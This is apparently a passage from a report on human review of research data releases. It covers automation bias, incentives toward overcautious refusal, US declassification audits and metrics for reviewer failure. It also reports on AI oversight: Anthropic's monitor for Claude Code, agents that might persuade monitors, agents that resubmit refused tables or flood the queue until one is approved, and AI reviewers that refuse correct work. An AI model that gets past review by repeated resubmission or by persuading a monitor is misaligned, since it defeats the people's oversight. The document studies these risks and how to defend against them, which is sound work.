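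A service could pass all four tests on paper even if its reviewers never used their authority. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist can confirm that a reviewer has the power to refuse, but only an experiment can show whether the reviewer would notice a reason to refuse.

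The British rules may also become firmer. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *The ICO's New Statutory Duty to Produce an AI Code of Practice* (August 2026), the guidance was still a draft and would be followed by a statutory code that courts would have to take into account in relevant cases.

### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy for automation bias is to have reviewers record their own decision before they see the AI's. They can change it afterwards, but the log keeps both versions. This prevents the AI's decision from influencing the first examination, which matters if advice affects where people look. There seems to be no trial of this in release review, so the case for it is inferred from studies like the eye-tracking one.

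If reviewers examine every request before seeing the AI's finding, they lose most of the time that AI pre-review was supposed to save. Suppose 30 requests arrive in a day, a full review takes 20 minutes, and accepting the AI's finding takes 2. If the AI approves 27 requests and the reviewer fully examines only the other 3, the work takes just under two hours. If the reviewer examines all 30 first, it takes ten hours. A service could hide the AI's finding for 5 randomly chosen requests among the 27, which would add an hour and a half, but the other 22 could still be rubber-stamped. Hiding it for the riskiest types of file would probably be a better use of the time.

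Requiring a stated reason takes less effort. The service has to require one for approvals as well as refusals, or reviewers will have an incentive to approve. Reviewers will soon be writing "no issues found" in a free-text box, so the form should ask for facts they can get only by opening the file, such as the smallest count and the earlier tables they compared the file with. Software can calculate the smallest count itself and check the reviewer's answer. At two minutes per request, this would add an hour to the 30-request day. The form must not fill in the answers automatically, and the reviewer must not get them from an AI assistant, or the answers will not show that the reviewer opened the file.

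Explanations from the AI are a less promising remedy because they can make a wrong answer more persuasive. *AI Consilium* describes a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues in which biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect. It also describes work by Umerenkov and colleagues in which explanations made physicians more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were shown, although the explanations contained significant errors.

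Showing reviewers evidence instead of a verdict avoids some of this. The reviewer would see that the smallest cell has 12 patients and that a table released in March covers 11 of the same people, rather than "low disclosure risk", and would then have to judge the risk. Anthropic did something similar with the model that checks Claude Code. That model receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's commentary, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When Anthropic included the commentary and the results returned by the agent's tools, the model did worse on a test set of real actions that had gone too far.

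Evidence takes longer to read than a verdict, and the reviewer needs enough training to interpret it. If the display shows only the cells that software flagged as suspicious, the reviewer may ignore everything else, much as the radiologists looked less at cancers that the AI had not flagged. The screen should therefore show the complete file next to the evidence.

Dratsch suggested other safeguards in the RSNA press release, including showing the system's confidence, teaching users how it reasons and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test any of them. In release review, accountability could make reviewers too cautious. If they expect blame for a false release but not for a false refusal, they can avoid blame by refusing whenever they are in doubt.

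Of the remedies, an independent second reviewer adds the most work, because it doubles the examination time. The AI Act requires something similar for remote biometric identification, where two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with possible exceptions for policing, migration, border control and asylum. The two-checker sequence described earlier would not meet this standard, because the second checker knows that the first has approved.

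Even separate reviewers may miss the same things. In Anthropic's test with planted commands, the automated check blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands and missed 116. The testers, who had not seen its verdicts, refused only 6 of those 116. They would have refused about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to those of the automated check. Adding their judgement to the check would have reduced the miss rate only from 11.0% to 10.4%. Trained output checkers should add more than that, but even an independent second review adds very little if the reviewer barely looks.

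The same results support letting software decide more routine requests alone. Anthropic's automated check caught 89% of the planted commands, far more than the testers did. It is less reliable on harder material, and in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes, and an irreversible release belongs in that category if there is real doubt about the file.

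For small tables that meet every rule, a service may be better off without a nominal human approval. The ICO gives employers a similar choice. They can either make human involvement real for every candidate or treat the decision as automated and apply the legal safeguards for automated decisions. A research service could let tested rules release its simplest tables and record those releases as automated, which would leave reviewers more time for files that need human judgment.

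## How review becomes too restrictive

A reviewer who worries about blame can refuse anything doubtful. If a table they approved later exposes a patient's information, the log shows that they approved it, and the data holder may have to answer to regulators and the press. If they refuse a harmless table, the researcher is annoyed for a while and then changes it. Nobody seems to have studied how output checkers respond to this imbalance, so the argument relies on the incentive and on evidence from other settings.

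Overcaution can take less visible forms than outright refusal. A cautious reviewer of the knee surgery table might insist on merging the older age groups, even though a count of 6 across a whole region is harmless. They might also leave the request until a colleague returns from holiday, which does not count against them if the service records only wrong releases. Managers have the same incentive, and they can avoid many difficult decisions by banning a type of output.

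### When refusing is the right decision

Some caution makes sense, because a false release usually does more harm than a false refusal. Suppose a data holder decides that it does 100 times as much. If a false refusal costs 1 and an output has probability p of being disclosive, then:

expected cost of releasing = 100 × p

expected cost of refusing = 1 × (1 − p)

Refusing has the lower expected loss when 100p is greater than 1 − p, that is, when p is above 1/101, or about 1%. The threshold depends on the ratio between the two losses.

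| Cost of a false release, if a false refusal costs 1 | Refuse when the probability of disclosure is above |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.1% |
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 0.1% |

If a wrong release counts as 100 times as bad as a false refusal, even a sensible reviewer will be wrong in most of their refusals. In the invented service with 1,000 outputs, reviewers made 65 refusals, of which 49 were false. But the 16 correct refusals prevented a loss of 1,600, while the 49 false ones caused a loss of only 49. A high share of false refusals therefore does not prove that reviewers are too cautious, although some of the 49 may have been tables that any trained person could see were safe.

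Reviewers become overcautious when they act on a higher ratio than the data holder's. A reviewer who expects a false release to end their career, and a false refusal to have no consequences, might behave as if the ratio were 1,000. Suppose this reviewer refuses 100 outputs that each have a 0.5% chance of being disclosive. On average, the refusals prevent half of one false release, which is as bad as 50 false refusals at the data holder's ratio, but they also block 99.5 safe outputs. The refusals protect the reviewer, but the service would have done better to release all 100 outputs.

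The calculation leaves out partial release, which is often the best choice. If a table has a 2% chance of being disclosive, the expected loss is 2 from releasing it unchanged and 0.98 from refusing it. If merging two rows would reduce the chance to 0.1% and remove a fifth of the table's value, the expected loss would fall to about 0.3. The same merge would be a mistake if the chance were already 0.1%, because it would sacrifice 0.2 in detail to avoid an expected loss of 0.1.

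It also takes the harms of disclosure and delay as known. A table from an HIV clinic could do far more damage than one about knee surgery, and a 2% risk of disclosure justifies refusal if disclosure is 100 times as harmful as delay, but not if it is 10 times as harmful. Patients bear the harm of disclosure while researchers bear the delay, so weighing the two is a moral judgement as much as a calculation. A scandal can also hurt other researchers, as UK Biobank's closure did.

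A reviewer cannot tell a 0.5% risk from a 2% risk by looking at a table. The data holder has to choose the ratio and turn it into working rules, such as a minimum count. If it leaves the choice to individual reviewers, each will apply a ratio that reflects what they personally stand to lose.

### Records that American agencies took back

The best measurements of overcautious restriction come from another setting, the classified records of the US government. After a 1995 presidential order, agencies declassified more than a billion pages in about a decade. They released some by mistake, and from 1999 they went back through the open shelves of the National Archives to remove them. A researcher, Matthew Aid, complained that historical records had disappeared. His complaint led to an investigation by the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), the part of the Archives that oversees how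 agencies classify and declassify information.

ISOO's *Audit of the Withdrawal of Records from Public Access* (2006) counted at least 25,315 withdrawn records and examined a sample of 1,353. The auditors called a withdrawal appropriate if at least some of the record clearly met the standards for continued classification. They called a withdrawal inappropriate if clearly no part of the record met those standards, or if the agency had broken the rules for reclassifying a record. Overall, they judged 64% appropriate, 12% questionable and 24% clearly inappropriate, but the results varied widely between the five re-reviews they sampled.

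| Re-review | Records withdrawn | Records sampled | Appropriate | Questionable | Clearly inappropriate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force | 17,702 | 403 | 74% | 18% | 8% |
| CIA, State Department files | 3,147 | 427 | 50% | 18% | 32% |
| Kennedy Library | 816 | 251 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| CIA, records found online | 254 | 138 | 78% | 9% | 13% |
| Emergency management agency (FEMA) | 134 | 134 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

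The overall figure of 24% exaggerates the problem, because ISOO sampled small re-reviews much more heavily than the Air Force's large one. If each re-review is weighted by its size, about 12% of the withdrawals were clearly inappropriate and 17% questionable. ISOO rejected all 134 FEMA withdrawals because the rules at the time forbade reclassification, though some of those records might have met the standards for secrecy.

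Even the Kennedy Library's excellent score is open to question. In one of the library's reviews, staff flagged 405 records and sent them to other agencies, which decided that 319 needed no protection. This may be because a record can meet the legal standard for secrecy and still be harmless enough to release. ISOO criticised agencies for often asking only whether they could keep a record classified, not whether they should.

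Agencies made the bad withdrawals for reasons like those that lead reviewers to refuse harmless tables. The CIA withdrew some records because they contained the word "intelligence" and others because a list of recipients named one of its officials, often someone who had worked there in the 1950s. ISOO accepted many of these withdrawals as technically appropriate, although agencies had already published some of the same information elsewhere. Agencies also made more mistakes when protecting another agency's information than when protecting their own. A reviewer who handles linked data from several data holders may likewise be strictest about the data they know least.

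When the CIA first reviewed the State Department files, it proposed to keep less than 1% of the flagged records entirely secret, release 68% with cuts and release 32% in full. It then withheld all the flagged records, along with a similar number of unclassified ones, so that nobody could work out from the gaps which ones mattered. Output checkers sometimes hide an extra table cell for a similar reason, but they can show how someone could otherwise use subtraction to recover a hidden value.

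ISOO's percentages are the shares of withdrawals that were wrong, not false refusal rates, which would require knowing how many safe records the agencies had examined and left public. The audit also found many mistaken releases, since most of the sampled records did contain information that met the standards for secrecy. The agencies became overcautious while correcting such releases, and a research service is likely to face the same temptation after a leak.

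### What the appeals panel decides

Anyone can ask an American agency to declassify a particular document. If the agency refuses, the requester can appeal within the agency and then to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP), whose members come from the main security departments, the National Archives and the White House. The 2018 and 2019 figures below come from ISCAP (2019), and the 2024 figures come from ISOO's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report to the President of the United States* (2025).

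| Fiscal year | Appeals decided | Documents | Released in full | Released in part | Refusal upheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 37 | 145 | 55 | 57 | 33 |
| 2019 | 24 | 88 | 22 | 25 | 41 |
| 2024 | 14 | 33 | 20 | 6 | 7 |

The panel released 77% of the documents in full or in part in 2018, 53% in 2019 and 79% in 2024. These swings are probably weak evidence of whether agencies became more or less cautious, because a single appeal can cover many documents. In 2024, 18 of the 33 documents came from one appeal about Iraq during the 1991 Gulf War.

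Agencies release most of what people ask for without any appeal. According to infoDOCKET's *NARA's Information Security Oversight Office Releases Annual Report to the President* (2015), agencies reviewed 597,498 pages on request in the 2014 fiscal year. They released 62% in full and 32% in part, and withheld 6% entirely. Appeals come only from requesters who had something withheld and cared enough to pursue it.

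LLRX's *Unlocking History* (2024), an article on a legal research site, describes how a small number of researchers file most of these appeals. They know the system and can choose the documents most likely to succeed. The panel then selects cases according to several factors instead of taking them in order, and most take many years. Its 2024 decisions included an appeal from 2014 about American involvement in Laos in 1961. After such a delay, a document that an agency had good reason to withhold may be harmless.

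Requesters can appeal when an agency misses its deadline, as well as when it refuses a request. ISOO's *Reforming the “Court of Last Resort” for Declassification Decisions* (2026) reports that missed deadlines account for more than half of the roughly 1,200 appeals now pending. The backlog was 221 in 2010. In the 2024 fiscal year, the panel decided 14 appeals and closed 44 others without a decision, while 34 new ones arrived. At that net rate, clearing the backlog would take about 50 years.

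### UK LLC's ban on exporting AI models

It is harder to say whether UK LLC is too restrictive. Researchers may use AI methods inside its environment, but under its policy of 21 May 2026 no AI model may leave "under any circumstances". UK LLC describes the policy as cautious and expects to revise it as the risks become better understood. It also cites possible concerns among participants and the public about data security, disclosure and biased results. It thinks it is likely to let researchers bring more into the environment, but does not predict that it will let models out.

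Services have good technical reasons to be cautious about releasing models. As described earlier, no available test can certify a model as safe, and nobody can recall a model after release. A model trained on linked records might expose many people at once, so the right cost ratio could be far above 100. If reviewers can't tell whether a model's risk is 0.1% or 5%, refusing every model may be the best a service can do. A ban on releasing models also spares a small service from hiring specialists to test them, and it treats every researcher alike.

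The ban's main scientific harm is that it makes results harder to reproduce. Suppose a team trains a model to predict which teenagers will later develop depression, and publishes its code and performance figures. Researchers elsewhere can use the code to train a new model on their own data. But if it performs badly, they won't know whether the original was flawed or their population is different. To find out, they would need to run the original model on their own data, which the ban prevents. Researchers with permission to use the same environment could still check the published figures there, if the environment keeps the model and the software it needs. Nobody seems to have measured how much research such bans prevent.

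The harm from a ban also depends on what counts as an AI model, which the policy does not define. A logistic regression with ten coefficients is a complete prediction model, and anyone can rebuild it from a table in a journal. A ban that covered it would block a useful and usually low-risk output, whereas a ban on large neural networks would be much easier to defend.

A blanket ban on exporting models, even a justified one, leaves no refusals in the log to examine, because researchers who know about the rule don't submit models. A service could ask project applicants which models they would export if the ban didn't exist, and test some of those models inside the environment without releasing them. The results would give the service some evidence for keeping or relaxing the ban.

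### How researchers respond

Researchers who expect a long wait have a reason to request everything they might need at once. If a decision takes two weeks, a researcher who needs 4 tables may request 40, in case a journal referee later asks for one of the others. The reviewer then has far more pairs of tables to compare, which lengthens the queue and gives the next researcher more reason to ask for too much. This is an inference from the incentive, since there seem to be no published figures on it. A service could check whether its requests get larger when waiting times get longer.

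Other researchers give up. ISOO observed that in the American archives, people short of time often abandoned a box of records if they had to make a special request and wait several days. It warned, "Access delayed can equate to access denied." Delay can grow without anyone deciding to be stricter. OGIS's *Appendix B (The Freedom of Information Act Ombudsman 2026 Report)* (2026) reports that across 25 American departments and agencies, the number of full-time staff handling freedom of information requests fell by 16% between the 2024 and 2025 fiscal years, and backlogs rose by 27%.

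Researchers with more influence ask for exemptions. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to the Oversight Committee report into data security*, Louise Thomas, a professor of metabolic imaging, called the recommendations from the UK Biobank investigation "perhaps unnecessarily strong". She argued that researchers who develop new ways to analyse scans need to work on them outside the platform, because their models can take months to build and run. She said this work will stop without an exemption. Thomas declared her interest as an imaging researcher.

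Her argument may be right, but such an exemption would take the scans out of the environment and away from release review. If a service is so restrictive that it has to grant many exemptions, it may protect the data less well than a more permissive service that grants none. Luc Rocher of the Oxford Internet Institute drew the opposite lesson from the same report. He said that UK Biobank data had leaked publicly hundreds of times in the past year, and called for investment in platforms that send researchers' code to the data.

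John Danesh, a Cambridge epidemiologist who sits on UK Biobank's access committee, said that unwarranted restriction delays discoveries and slows progress for patients, and that these harms are "rarely visible". A patient who would have benefited from an abandoned study has no way of knowing it existed.

### When an agent revises the output

Agents could make needless refusals even harder to notice. If a reviewer refuses the knee table, a researcher who made it by hand may argue rather than spend an afternoon redoing it. An agent can merge the two older age groups and resubmit the table within a minute. The reviewer approves it and nobody complains, but the published table no longer shows that complications were less common among patients aged 70 and over.

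The researcher may not know about the refusal if the agent reports only that the service has released the table. The loss could also happen before submission if an agent told to avoid refusals uses broad age groups from the start. The service's refusal rate would then fall while the agent's outputs became less useful. No published study appears to have measured either effect.

A service can reduce the problem by notifying the researcher directly of every refusal and requiring a person to accept each cut. It should also keep the first version of the output inside the environment and link it to the released version, so that someone can compare the two and judge whether the cut was necessary.

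### Corrections for overcaution

The data holder can start by changing reviewers' incentive to refuse outputs. It can put in writing its rules and how much worse it considers a wrongful release than a wrongful refusal, and take responsibility for any release that followed them. Reviewers who applied the rules carefully should not be punished if a release turns out badly. Without that assurance, they will keep protecting themselves, whatever form the service asks them to fill in.

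Each refusal should have a reason code and name the rule behind it. Codes such as "small count", "differencing" or "unclear description" let the service separate disclosure problems from paperwork problems. The named rule should be specific enough to check, such as "minimum count of 10, patients aged 70 and over". Some outputs are risky even though they break no written rule, as in the earlier example where all 12 patients under 50 had the complication. Reviewers therefore also need a code for judgement, and should explain in writing each refusal that uses it.

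In the American audit, ISOO found that the notices left in place of withdrawn records gave so little information that researchers struggled to decide whether to challenge the withdrawal. It got the agencies to agree to identify each record and the reason as precisely as they could, and to tell the public how many records they had withdrawn. ISOO's *FY 2009 Report of Withdrawals* shows that this public reporting continued three years later. A research service could publish similar totals by reason code. It may have to withhold some details, because explaining a differencing problem could reveal another project's unpublished results.

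The review form should offer partial release before refusal. For the knee table, the reviewer could immediately approve the patient numbers and the two younger groups' complication counts. The reviewer would withhold the last group's count, and the total that would reveal it, while the researcher argues for an exception. This would give the researcher some results to work with, but the service must treat those results as already released when it makes the final decision.

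A deadline prevents a reviewer from refusing by delay only if missing it has a consequence. American agencies have a year to answer a declassification request and 180 days to decide an internal appeal. Under a notice from ISOO (2026), the appeals panel can send an overdue case back to the agency, which then gets another full year or 180 days. That gives a slow agency little reason to hurry. A research service would do better to set its deadlines in days and pass an overdue request to a different reviewer. It should never approve a request automatically because time has run out, or an agent that flooded the queue could get files released without review.

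A successful appeal should also change later decisions. The American notice requires agencies to update their classification guides after a panel decision, apply the decision in their own reviews and tell the panel about other pending cases it might affect. LLRX had recommended in 2024 that agencies be required to treat the panel's decisions as precedents. If a research service allows the knee table on appeal because the 6 patients came from twenty hospitals, it should add that reasoning to its guidance, including the circumstances as well as the number, so that the next researcher doesn't have to repeat the argument.

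Since most researchers never appeal, the service also needs to review a random sample of its refusals, including cases where it asked for cuts or the researcher abandoned the request. Another reviewer should examine the original output without knowing what the first decided. If the service samples some types of output more heavily than others, it should weight the results by how common each type is, or it will repeat the distortion in ISOO's 24%. Where the two reviewers disagree, a third person has to decide who was right, because the second reviewer may have missed a problem the first one found.

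## Which rates reveal which failure

As earlier examples showed, a single approval rate reveals little about how carefully reviewers work, and a change in the rate is hardly more informative. A manager who wants an early warning will probably still look at the approval rate first, because every service can calculate it from its log, while rereading a sample of refusals takes time.

Suppose a service receives 1,000 outputs, of which 10 are disclosive, and its reviewers refuse 2% of the 990 safe ones. They approve about 970 safe outputs. With a miss rate of 10%, they also approve 1 disclosive output, and the approval rate is 97.1%. If the miss rate rises to 50%, they approve 5, and the approval rate is 97.5%. The service then releases five times as many disclosive outputs, but its approval rate rises by only 0.4 percentage points. Chance alone typically moves the approval rate of a batch this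 size by about half a point.

Improvements can also raise the approval rate. If the miss rate stayed at 10% and reviewers refused 1.6% of safe outputs instead of 2%, the approval rate would also be 97.5%. If better training instead halved the number of disclosive outputs that researchers submit, it would be 97.6%. A manager who sees the rate go up can't tell whether reviewers are missing more disclosive outputs, reviewers are refusing fewer safe ones, or researchers are submitting fewer disclosive ones.

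In their 2024 guide for data services, Green and colleagues found little evidence or agreement on how to develop useful metrics for output checking. They say the number of requests handled is easy to collect but of limited value, and warn that counting emails between checkers and researchers could create perverse incentives.

### Ten rates and how they move

The table below lists ten rates that a service could collect. The expected directions are inferred from the causes of each failure, and nobody has measured them all in release review. Test items are outputs whose correct decision the service already knows, including those it seeds in the queue.

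| Rate | Formula | Fatigue | Rubber-stamping | Overcaution | How early it moves | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miss rate on seeded items | Disclosive test items approved ÷ disclosive test items decided | Up | Up sharply | Down | Early, if items arrive every week | Easier or harder items; reviewers who recognise them |
| False refusal rate | Safe test items refused or cut ÷ safe test items decided | Up or down | Down | Up | Early, if items arrive every week | A stricter rule |
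| Review time for length and difficulty | Actual minutes ÷ usual minutes for that type and size of file | Up or down | Down, and similar for every file | Up | Within days | New software; practice; interruptions |
| Accuracy by position in the shift | Share of test items decided correctly in the last hour − share in the first hour | Down | Little change, but poor all day | Little change | Slowly, because each hour has few test items | Hard requests left until last |
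| Share of requests changed | Requests returned or refused ÷ first submissions | Up or down | Down | Up | Within weeks | Researcher training; new file types; badly completed forms |
| Agreement between reviewers | Files with matching independent votes ÷ files with two votes | Down | Up if both do it | Down if only one is strict | Within weeks | Easier files; discussion before voting |
| Agreement with AI advice when it is wrong | Wrong AI findings followed ÷ wrong AI findings shown | Up | Up sharply for false all-clears | Down for false all-clears, up for false alarms | Early, if test items include wrong findings | A new AI model that makes different mistakes |
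| Appeal reversals | Refusals overturned ÷ appeals decided | Up slightly | Few appeals to count | Up | Months later | Which researchers appeal, and about what |
| Queue age | Median age of undecided requests | Up | Down | Up | Within days | Staff absence; bursts of requests from agents |
| Withdrawals | Requests abandoned ÷ requests submitted | Little change | Down | Up | Weeks to months | Cancelled projects; agents that replace their own requests |

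Rubber-stamping can look like excellent service because the queue gets shorter, researchers withdraw fewer requests, and hardly anyone appeals. A service that tracks only speed and complaints would probably rate its least attentive reviewers highly. Of the ten rates, the miss rate on seeded items and the rate of agreement with wrong AI advice are the two most likely to reveal the problem.

The miss rate also depends on where the count starts. Suppose software wrongly clears 15% of disclosive outputs before a human sees them, and reviewers miss 10% of the rest. The reviewers' own miss rate is 10%, but the service releases 23.5% of disclosive outputs (0.15 + 0.85 × 0.10). In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) propose an end-to-end measure for AI companies that monitor their own agents. They would plant flaws in the agents' work and count how many get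 past both the AI monitors and the human reviewers. The starting point matters there because people review so little of the work. According to figures cited in the paper, automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts a week and people read about 50.

### Reading the indirect rates

Most of the ten rates are indirect signs of how well reviewers are working, and each can mislead.

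Review time is only informative relative to the work involved, so the warning sign is a reviewer who spends as long on 4 tables as on 40. *Running the OpenSAFELY Output Checking Service* (2023) describes how the Bennett Institute, the Oxford institute behind OpenSAFELY, asked its reviewers to log their time on 75 requests. About 55% took less than 10 minutes and about 95% less than 30. Ten minutes might be plenty for one small table but far too short for a long report. The institute also cautions that the number of files is a poor guide to workload, because file types vary and researchers divide their outputs differently. A service therefore needs its own record of how long each type and size of file usually takes.

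A better display can also shorten reviews. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, tested one that showed a task's requirements and the assumptions an AI agent had made. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully change.

Long reviews may not be careful. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of 36 people overseeing an AI agent, participants ran tests and inspected outputs but often failed to produce the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they caught varied widely. *Counting the Bandages* (2026) examined reviews of drafts with planted errors. In all 20 reviews where the reviewer looked up a line exposing the wrong figure, the reviewer corrected it. In all 16 reviews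 where the error got through, the reviewer had never looked at such a line.

Neither study involved output checkers, but both suggest recording what a reviewer opened as well as how long the review took. If a table differs from an earlier release by one patient, the log would show whether the reviewer opened that release. A reviewer who approved the table without opening the earlier release could not have found the problem by comparing the two, however long they spent.

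The share of requests changed is hard to interpret without reasons. OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* lists the most common ones for rejecting an output:

| Reason | Approximate share of rejections |
|---|---|
| Counts not rounded | 30% |
| Too little context to review the output | 25% |
| Small counts not properly removed | 20% |
| Underlying data not supplied | 10% |
| Unsupported file type | 10% |

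Nearly half of these rejections concern missing information or the wrong type of file. If agents started completing the forms properly, the share of requests changed could fall substantially with no change in how reviewers checked for disclosure. Changes in procedure can also affect the counts. The Office for National Statistics (ONS) used to clear outputs at more than one level but moved to a single level in June 2024, according to ADR UK's *New process at the ONS aims to speed up output clearance* (2024). Any difference in counts before and after that date would reflect the new procedure more than the reviewers' performance.

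Raw agreement between reviewers is almost as uninformative as the approval rate. Two reviewers who each refused 2% of files at random would agree on 96% of files (0.98² + 0.02²). Among files that at least one reviewer refused, the share that the other approved is more useful. The metrics that Green and colleagues collected from practitioners include a similar one, the number of outputs that one checker missed and another caught.

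The votes have to be independent, so a service whose two checkers work in sequence can't use this measure. OpenSAFELY could, because its two checkers vote on every file before they see each other's decisions and discuss any conflict. However, OpenSAFELY's *Review a request* explains that if a checker returns a request early, the system resets the votes and deletes the comments from that round. Returning a request early saves work when a researcher has spotted a mistake. But a service that wants to measure agreement should keep a record of the votes it resets, because early returns may include many of the requests with obvious problems.

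A service should compare how often reviewers follow the AI's advice when it is right and when it is wrong. A reviewer who follows 95% of right advice and 30% of wrong advice is distinguishing between them, while one who follows 60% of each is not. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) formally separates this ability from a general readiness to accept advice. In one of its datasets, on detecting deception, the AI was right 87% of the time and people working alone only 51%, so those people would have done better by accepting more advice.

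Queue age should cover the whole wait, including any rounds of questions. ONS told researchers in a newsletter that output requests take five working days, and that the five days restart whenever a researcher answers a query. Suppose staff send a query on the fourth day, send a second query four days after the first reply, and approve the output four days after the second reply. Every response meets the target, but the researcher has waited at least 12 working days. OpenSAFELY's published times can also miss part of the wait, because they run from the request to the first response rather than to the release.

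Timing each stage separately helps show where delays occur. Pistillo and colleagues describe an incident at OpenAI where monitoring flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it 3 minutes later, but the agent's run continued for another 2.5 hours. An average of the first two times would have looked excellent. For release review, the stages might be the wait for a reviewer, the review itself, the wait for the researcher's reply and any wait for the data holder's consent. The service fully controls only the first two.

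### Separating poor judgement from a shifted threshold

If reviewers start refusing more outputs, they may have become worse at recognising disclosive ones or more suspicious. These problems have different remedies. Signal detection theory, a method from the psychology of perception, separates them using two rates. H is the share of disclosive outputs that reviewers refuse (one minus the miss rate), and F is the share of safe outputs that they refuse (the false refusal rate).

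d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The theory assumes that every output gives the reviewer an impression of risk. Impressions of safe outputs form one bell curve, and impressions of disclosive outputs form another of the same width, centred on a higher risk. The reviewer refuses any output whose apparent risk is above a cut-off. The function z converts a share into the point on a standard bell curve that has that share of the curve below it, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.9) is 1.28 and z(0.1) is −1.28.

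The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves. A reviewer with a d′ of 0 can't tell safe outputs from disclosive ones. The second, c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. A positive c means the reviewer is lenient and needs a stronger impression of risk before refusing, while a negative c means the reviewer is strict. Some studies count approval rather than refusal as the positive response, which reverses the sign of c.

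For a baseline reviewer who refuses 90% of disclosive items and 10% of safe ones, d′ is 1.28 − (−1.28) = 2.56, and c is −½(1.28 − 1.28) = 0. The table shows this reviewer alongside three hypothetical failures. The last column shows the approval rate if 1% of outputs were disclosive.

| Case | H | F | d′ | c | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.90 | 0.10 | 2.56 | 0 | 89% |
| Fatigue | 0.75 | 0.20 | 1.52 | 0.08 | 79% |
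| Overcaution | 0.99 | 0.40 | 2.58 | −1.04 | 59% |
| Rubber-stamping | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.41 | 1.85 | 98% |

The approval rate falls under both fatigue and overcaution, but for different reasons. The tired reviewer's d′ has dropped by one point while c has barely moved, so mistakes of both kinds increase. The overcautious reviewer distinguishes the two kinds of output as well as the baseline reviewer does but has set a much lower cut-off. Rest or smaller requests might help the tired reviewer, while the overcautious reviewer needs clearer rules and an assurance that nobody will punish a reasonable approval. The rubber-stamping reviewer has a very lenient c, and a d′ close to 0 because the decision hardly depends on what is in the file.

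Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found a shift of this kind in AI reviewers. They had five language models judge recommendations in 19 tasks, such as choosing a restaurant that met a customer's criteria. Half the recommendations contained a planted error, and the evidence that exposed it was always visible. The researchers varied how thoroughly the assistant claimed to have checked its own work. As the claims became more elaborate, the models' accuracy fell from 80% to 70%. The models became better at telling correct recommendations from flawed ones (d′ rose from 2.42 to 2.68), but also more inclined to reject both (c fell from −0.94 to −1.58). They still caught nearly every error, but they refused 60% of the correct recommendations instead of 39%.

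Most of the change came from three of the five models, and the study did not test people. Still, some AI reviewers used for pre-review may become more likely to refuse a safe table if an agent attaches a long account of its own diligence. Chen and colleagues recommend tracking both an AI reviewer's accuracy and how often it refuses work known to be good.

*Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) used the same separation and found that people with different kinds of AI support had similar overall accuracy, but those who received a recommendation required less evidence before they acted. A service that compared only the accuracy of reviewers with and without AI advice could miss such a change.

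### What the two measures can't separate

Real failures occur in combination, and d′ and c don't identify their causes. Suppose the baseline reviewer, under pressure, examines half the files as carefully as before and approves the rest unopened. H falls to 0.45 and F to 0.05, giving a d′ of 1.52 and a c of 0.89. The d′ is the same as the tired reviewer's, although this reviewer still judges the files they open as well as before. The more lenient c is a clue, and the log of opened files would show that half were never opened.

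Averages over a team can be even more misleading. If half the test items go to the overcautious reviewer and half to the rubber-stamping one, the combined H is 0.52 and F is 0.21, giving a d′ of 0.86 and a c of 0.38. A reader might conclude that the team's reviewers are slightly lenient and have poor judgement, which describes neither of them. A service should calculate the measures for each reviewer if it has enough test items, and otherwise at least look at the individual decisions.

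A perfect score makes d′ infinite because z(1) is infinite. The usual correction, given for example in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), adds 0.5 to the number of refusals and 1 to the number of items. A reviewer who refuses all 20 disclosive items then gets an H of 20.5/21, and one who refuses all 200 gets 200.5/201. With the same F, the second reviewer's d′ is about 0.8 higher, even though both refused every disclosive item. Comparisons of d′ therefore need similar numbers of test items.

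The measures also depend on someone's decision about which items are disclosive, and the SACRO manual says there is no agreed measure of disclosiveness. H and F show how closely a reviewer follows the service's own rulings, so both can change suddenly if the service changes those rulings.

### Separating agent-made requests

A service should calculate every rate separately for requests made by agents and by people, because a change in the mix can hide a change in the reviewing. In this invented example, the false refusal rate rises for both groups but falls overall:

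| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| False refusal rate, human-made outputs | 10% | 12% |
| False refusal rate, agent-made outputs | 2% | 3% |
| Share of safe outputs made by agents | 10% | 60% |
| Overall false refusal rate | 9.2% | 6.6% |

The overall rate has dropped only because agents now submit most of the safe outputs, and the agents' outputs happen to be easy to approve. A manager who saw only the bottom row would conclude that reviewers had become less cautious. With different numbers, the same kind of shift in who submits outputs could make a stable team appear to be failing.

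Many requests will fall between the two groups. An agent may have written the code for a table that a person chose and described, or a person may have written the code and had the agent write the description. A simple form could record who wrote the code, who selected the outputs and who wrote the description. Who selected the outputs probably matters most for volume, and who wrote the description for mislabelling, though nobody seems to have tested either.

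Reviewers may treat a request differently if they can see that an agent made it. A service could measure this effect by hiding the agent label on a random half of requests and comparing the decisions, as long as reviewers still saw the code and everything else they needed to judge disclosure.

### Counting resubmissions

Agents also distort rates by trying again. Suppose an agent submits a disclosive table, and the reviewer has a 10% chance of missing the problem. If the reviewer refuses the table, the agent changes the layout and resubmits it with the problem still there. If every attempt has an independent 10% chance of approval, the chance of at least one approval in n attempts is:

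1 − 0.9ⁿ

This is 19% for two attempts, 41% for five, 65% for ten and 88% for twenty.

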